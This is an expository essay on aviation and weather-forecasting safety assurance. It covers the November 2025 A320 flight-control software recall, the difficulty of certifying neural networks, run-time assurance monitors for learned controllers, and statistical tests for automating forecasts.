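### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without any command from its pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) reports that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The crew diverted to Tampa and some passengers went to hospital, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*.

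Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA (2025) identified the affected computer as the ELAC B with version L104, and accepted version L103+ as safe. Airlines had to make the change before further flights. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) also requires airlines to replace or modify each affected computer.

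Radiation can change a number stored in a computer's memory by flipping a single bit. Designers have known this for decades and build in checks, but new software can weaken that protection even if the hardware stays the same. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system-safety specialists, one contributor explains that a newer program could in theory be more susceptible than earlier ones. The discussion also cites a FlightGlobal report linking the A320 grounding to an update designed to protect against loss of control. If that is right, an update meant to make the aircraft safer in one way introduced a new hazard, and the hours flown with the older version were no evidence about the new one.

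A particle usually upsets one computer at a time, so having several helps. But every copy of the software has the same weakness, and a strong solar storm would expose thousands of aircraft to it on the same day, a risk that an average rate per flight hour doesn't show.

It remains unclear why the aircraft's internal checks did not reject the bad command before the nose dropped. In a later directive, EASA (2026) still described the computer's malfunction as a "possible contributing factor". It said the worst case was an elevator movement that could overload the aircraft's structure.

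Within a month of one aircraft's brief dive, Airbus had identified a likely cause and regulators had ordered a fix for thousands of aircraft. They were lucky that the aircraft survived the first known case. Monitoring aircraft in service can prevent a fault from causing further accidents, but it can prevent the first only if the fault causes a less serious incident beforehand.

### Why learned components fit this process badly

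Suppose engineers want a neural network to find the runway in camera images. They train a network mainly because they can't write a complete set of rules for what a runway looks like. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and no engineer can link any one of them to a requirement. The training images in effect become part of the requirements. If none of them shows a snow-covered runway, the engineers may not notice the gap until an aircraft approaches one.

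The usual tests of code also reveal much less about a neural network. A single image may run every line of its program, so a test can cover all the code while covering very few of the situations the network will face. Small changes to an image can produce large errors. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) records a workshop at which the engineer Mary Cummings showed that a few pieces of tape could make a computer read a stop sign as a speed limit. She considered such systems too "brittle" for uses that need safety certification. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, but the airliner standard concerns the worst errors, and a better average score doesn't show how rare those are.

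Repairs to a neural network are also harder to check. In ordinary software, an engineer can often correct a few lines and work out what else the change affects. Retraining a network may change its response to any image, so engineers have to repeat much of the earlier testing. Adding a second network trained on the same images is a weak safeguard, because the two may have the same weaknesses, as the learned weather models did on record-breaking days.

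A learned component isn't necessarily less reliable than ordinary software. If engineers stop training it before approval, it will give the same answer to the same image every time. Testing can't prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate for either. But tracing requirements and inspecting the code provide other evidence that ordinary software is reliable, and they provide much less evidence for a learned component.

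Regulators are trying to develop a substitute. EASA published its first detailed proposals on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposals cover machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the system on data it has not seen. According to Ryan's 2026 account, the agency is still working towards requirements.

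The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan of work, not a set of approval rules. It favours starting with lower-risk uses, and it distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint group on AI since 2019. Their process standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft when EASA published its proposals. None of this work yet gives manufacturers an established way to give a learned component sole control of a function whose failure could destroy an airliner.

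### A simple monitor for a complicated machine

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a complicated component that they can't fully verify. The component flies the aircraft, and many times a second a much simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft could still recover. If recovery is about to become impossible, the monitor hands control to a simple backup. Engineers can write requirements for the monitor and the backup and check both in the usual way. The fighter's ground collision system works like this, with the pilot in place of the complicated component.

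Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail on one such occasion in 100,000:

(1 in 10,000) × (1 in 100,000) = 1 in a billion

Each part of that claim is much easier to test than the whole. By the 3 ÷ n rule, testing the first part takes about 30,000 hours without a dangerous command. Testing the second takes about 300,000 successful rescues, which a simulator could provide.

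The weak point is again anything the controller and the monitor share. If a faulty sensor misleads both once in 10 million hours, the system can fail 100 times as often as the standard allows, however good the monitor's software is. The monitor therefore needs its own sensors wherever possible.

As with the fighter system, engineers have to set the timing so that the monitor neither interrupts safe flights nor acts too late. The backup also needs somewhere safe to take the aircraft. It can climb away from a hill, but not after both engines have stopped. If the backup is a pilot who has been watching for hours, the design depends on that person taking over suddenly, which people find hard.

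Run-time assurance also needs a boundary that sensors can measure, such as height above the ground, so it can't check most of a captain's decisions.

### Forecasts can be checked every day

A weather forecast has no such boundary when a forecaster issues it, but the forecaster can check it against the actual weather within days. A service that predicts each day's temperature in 500 towns can check more than 180,000 predictions a year. These checks aren't all independent, because one misplaced weather front can spoil the forecast for a whole region. Even so, 1,000 days without a serious regional error would show that such errors probably happen on fewer than 3 days in 1,000.

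This evidence is much weaker for rare events. Even if a model had correctly predicted all 23 episodes of rapid intensification in the 2025 Atlantic season, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in eight, by the 3 ÷ n rule. To show that it misses fewer than one in 100, the model would have to predict about 300 in a row, which would take 13 seasons like 2025. Its developers would probably replace it several times before then.

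Cangialosi and colleagues found that the average official track error from 2021 to 2025 was higher than the median at every forecast range, because a few forecasts had very large errors. Official track forecasts were also more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings were in force, probably because aircraft were taking more measurements. A model's accuracy over the open ocean may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy near land.

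Past weather records limit how thoroughly engineers can test a learned weather model, even though it resembles the slow systems that Butler and Finelli thought were testable. The model typically makes four forecasts a day, and each takes only minutes to run. But each test needs real weather with a known outcome, and faster computers can't supply more past hurricanes. Forty years of data with four starting times a day provide about 58,000 cases, and the model has already trained on most of them.

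### Evidence for issuing a forecast without review

A weather service can stop reviewing a machine's forecasts, even imperfect ones, once it has shown that the review no longer improves them enough to be worthwhile. To test this, it could store both the machine's forecasts and the reviewed versions for at least a year, without changing the model, and then compare the number of large errors in each set as well as the average error.

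As in the earlier override calculation, the review helps only if it corrects more large errors than it adds. If the review does help, the service should find out on which days it helps.

Temperature forecasts are likely to need human review most on unusual days, so a weather service could sensibly start by automating forecasts for ordinary days and sending the rest to a person. It might flag a forecast if it is close to a local record, if it differs sharply from a physics-based model's forecast, or if important measurements are missing. The service could then test this rule on past disasters. Even if the rule flagged all of the last 50, it might still miss up to 6 per cent of future ones, so forecasters should also spot-check the forecasts it doesn't flag.

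An automatic service also needs a plan for when the machine's forecast is late, missing or wrong. Cangialosi and colleagues report that some AI models were not consistently available on time in 2025. The service would need a second source of forecasts, a check for impossible values, and someone on duty who can withdraw a bad forecast.

Machines could probably pass this test soon for ordinary temperature forecasts, where they already match people. They probably could not pass it soon for hurricane warnings, because from 2023 to 2025 human forecasters still caught more episodes of rapid intensification than the models did.
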